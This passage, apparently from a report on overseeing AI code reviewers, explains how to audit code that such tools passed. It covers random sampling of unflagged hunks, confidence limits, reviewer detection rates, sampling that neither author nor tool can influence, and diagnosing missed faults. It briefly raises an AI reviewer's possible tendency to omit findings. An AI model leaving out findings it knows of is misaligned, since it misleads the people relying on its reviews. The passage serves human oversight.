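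The human evidence that Bodkin and colleagues cite is also indirect. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to have a similar effect, which is plausible. It may be harder to tell whether staff at AI companies can still meet the standard. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If that is common, many teams would fail at first, and a company would be tempted to make the questions easier.

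### Random inspection of unflagged code

Random inspection is the most direct way to find out what a tool leaves behind. The team pools the unflagged hunks from many changes, draws some at random, and has people read them closely. If a share *p* of all the unflagged hunks are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no fault is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 60 hunks and no faults, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged hunks are faulty. Dividing 3 by the number of hunks approximates this upper limit.

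| Hunks inspected, none faulty | Upper limit on the share that are faulty | Reading time at 10 minutes per hunk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 250 hours |

If the inspectors found one fault in the 60, the limit would rise to 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that inspection would have found any fault in the sample. If people find only half the faults in the hunks they read, the upper limit on the true rate after 60 clean results is about 10% instead of 5%. Unaided reviewers in the GPT-4 experiment found about half the planted issues, so half is not a pessimistic assumption. A team can measure what share of faults its inspectors find by adding hunks with known faults to the sample. The inspectors should also have time to read the surrounding code.

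Even with a limit of 5%, a change with 40 unflagged hunks could contain two faults on average. In the earlier example of a 50-hunk change, 2.5% of the unflagged hunks were faulty, and a sample of 60 from code like that would contain no fault 22% of the time. A small sample can show that a tool leaves many faults behind, but finding no faults in one isn't enough to show that the tool is good. Severe faults are rarer still, so a team should draw more of its sample from code that handles payments or passwords and calculate a separate limit for that code.

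The result applies only to the kind of code and the version of the tool that the team sampled. A new model, a changed prompt or a different filter could make it obsolete, so there is reason to inspect a few hunks every week instead of many once a year. Hunks from the same change tend to share an author and a purpose, so 60 hunks from 60 changes are more informative than 60 from a single change. A computer should draw the sample after the AI reviewer has finished, so neither the code's author nor the tool can influence which hunks people read.

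The team can also investigate why the tool missed each fault. If the logs show that a filter removed the finding, the team can adjust the threshold. Otherwise, someone can ask the model a neutral question about that hunk. If the model then describes the fault, and seldom raises false alarms about sound hunks, the cause may be its instructions or its tendency to omit findings. If it still calls the code correct, the team probably needs a different reviewer or has to write down the rule that the model lacks.

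The arithmetic holds without an experiment, but the inspection depends on how well people read the code. Experiments with planted bugs have measured how often reviewers find a fault in code they know they have to review. None of the experiments described here measured how well people read a random hunk that an AI reviewer has already passed. Reviewers might well be less careful with such a hunk if they expect to find nothing.
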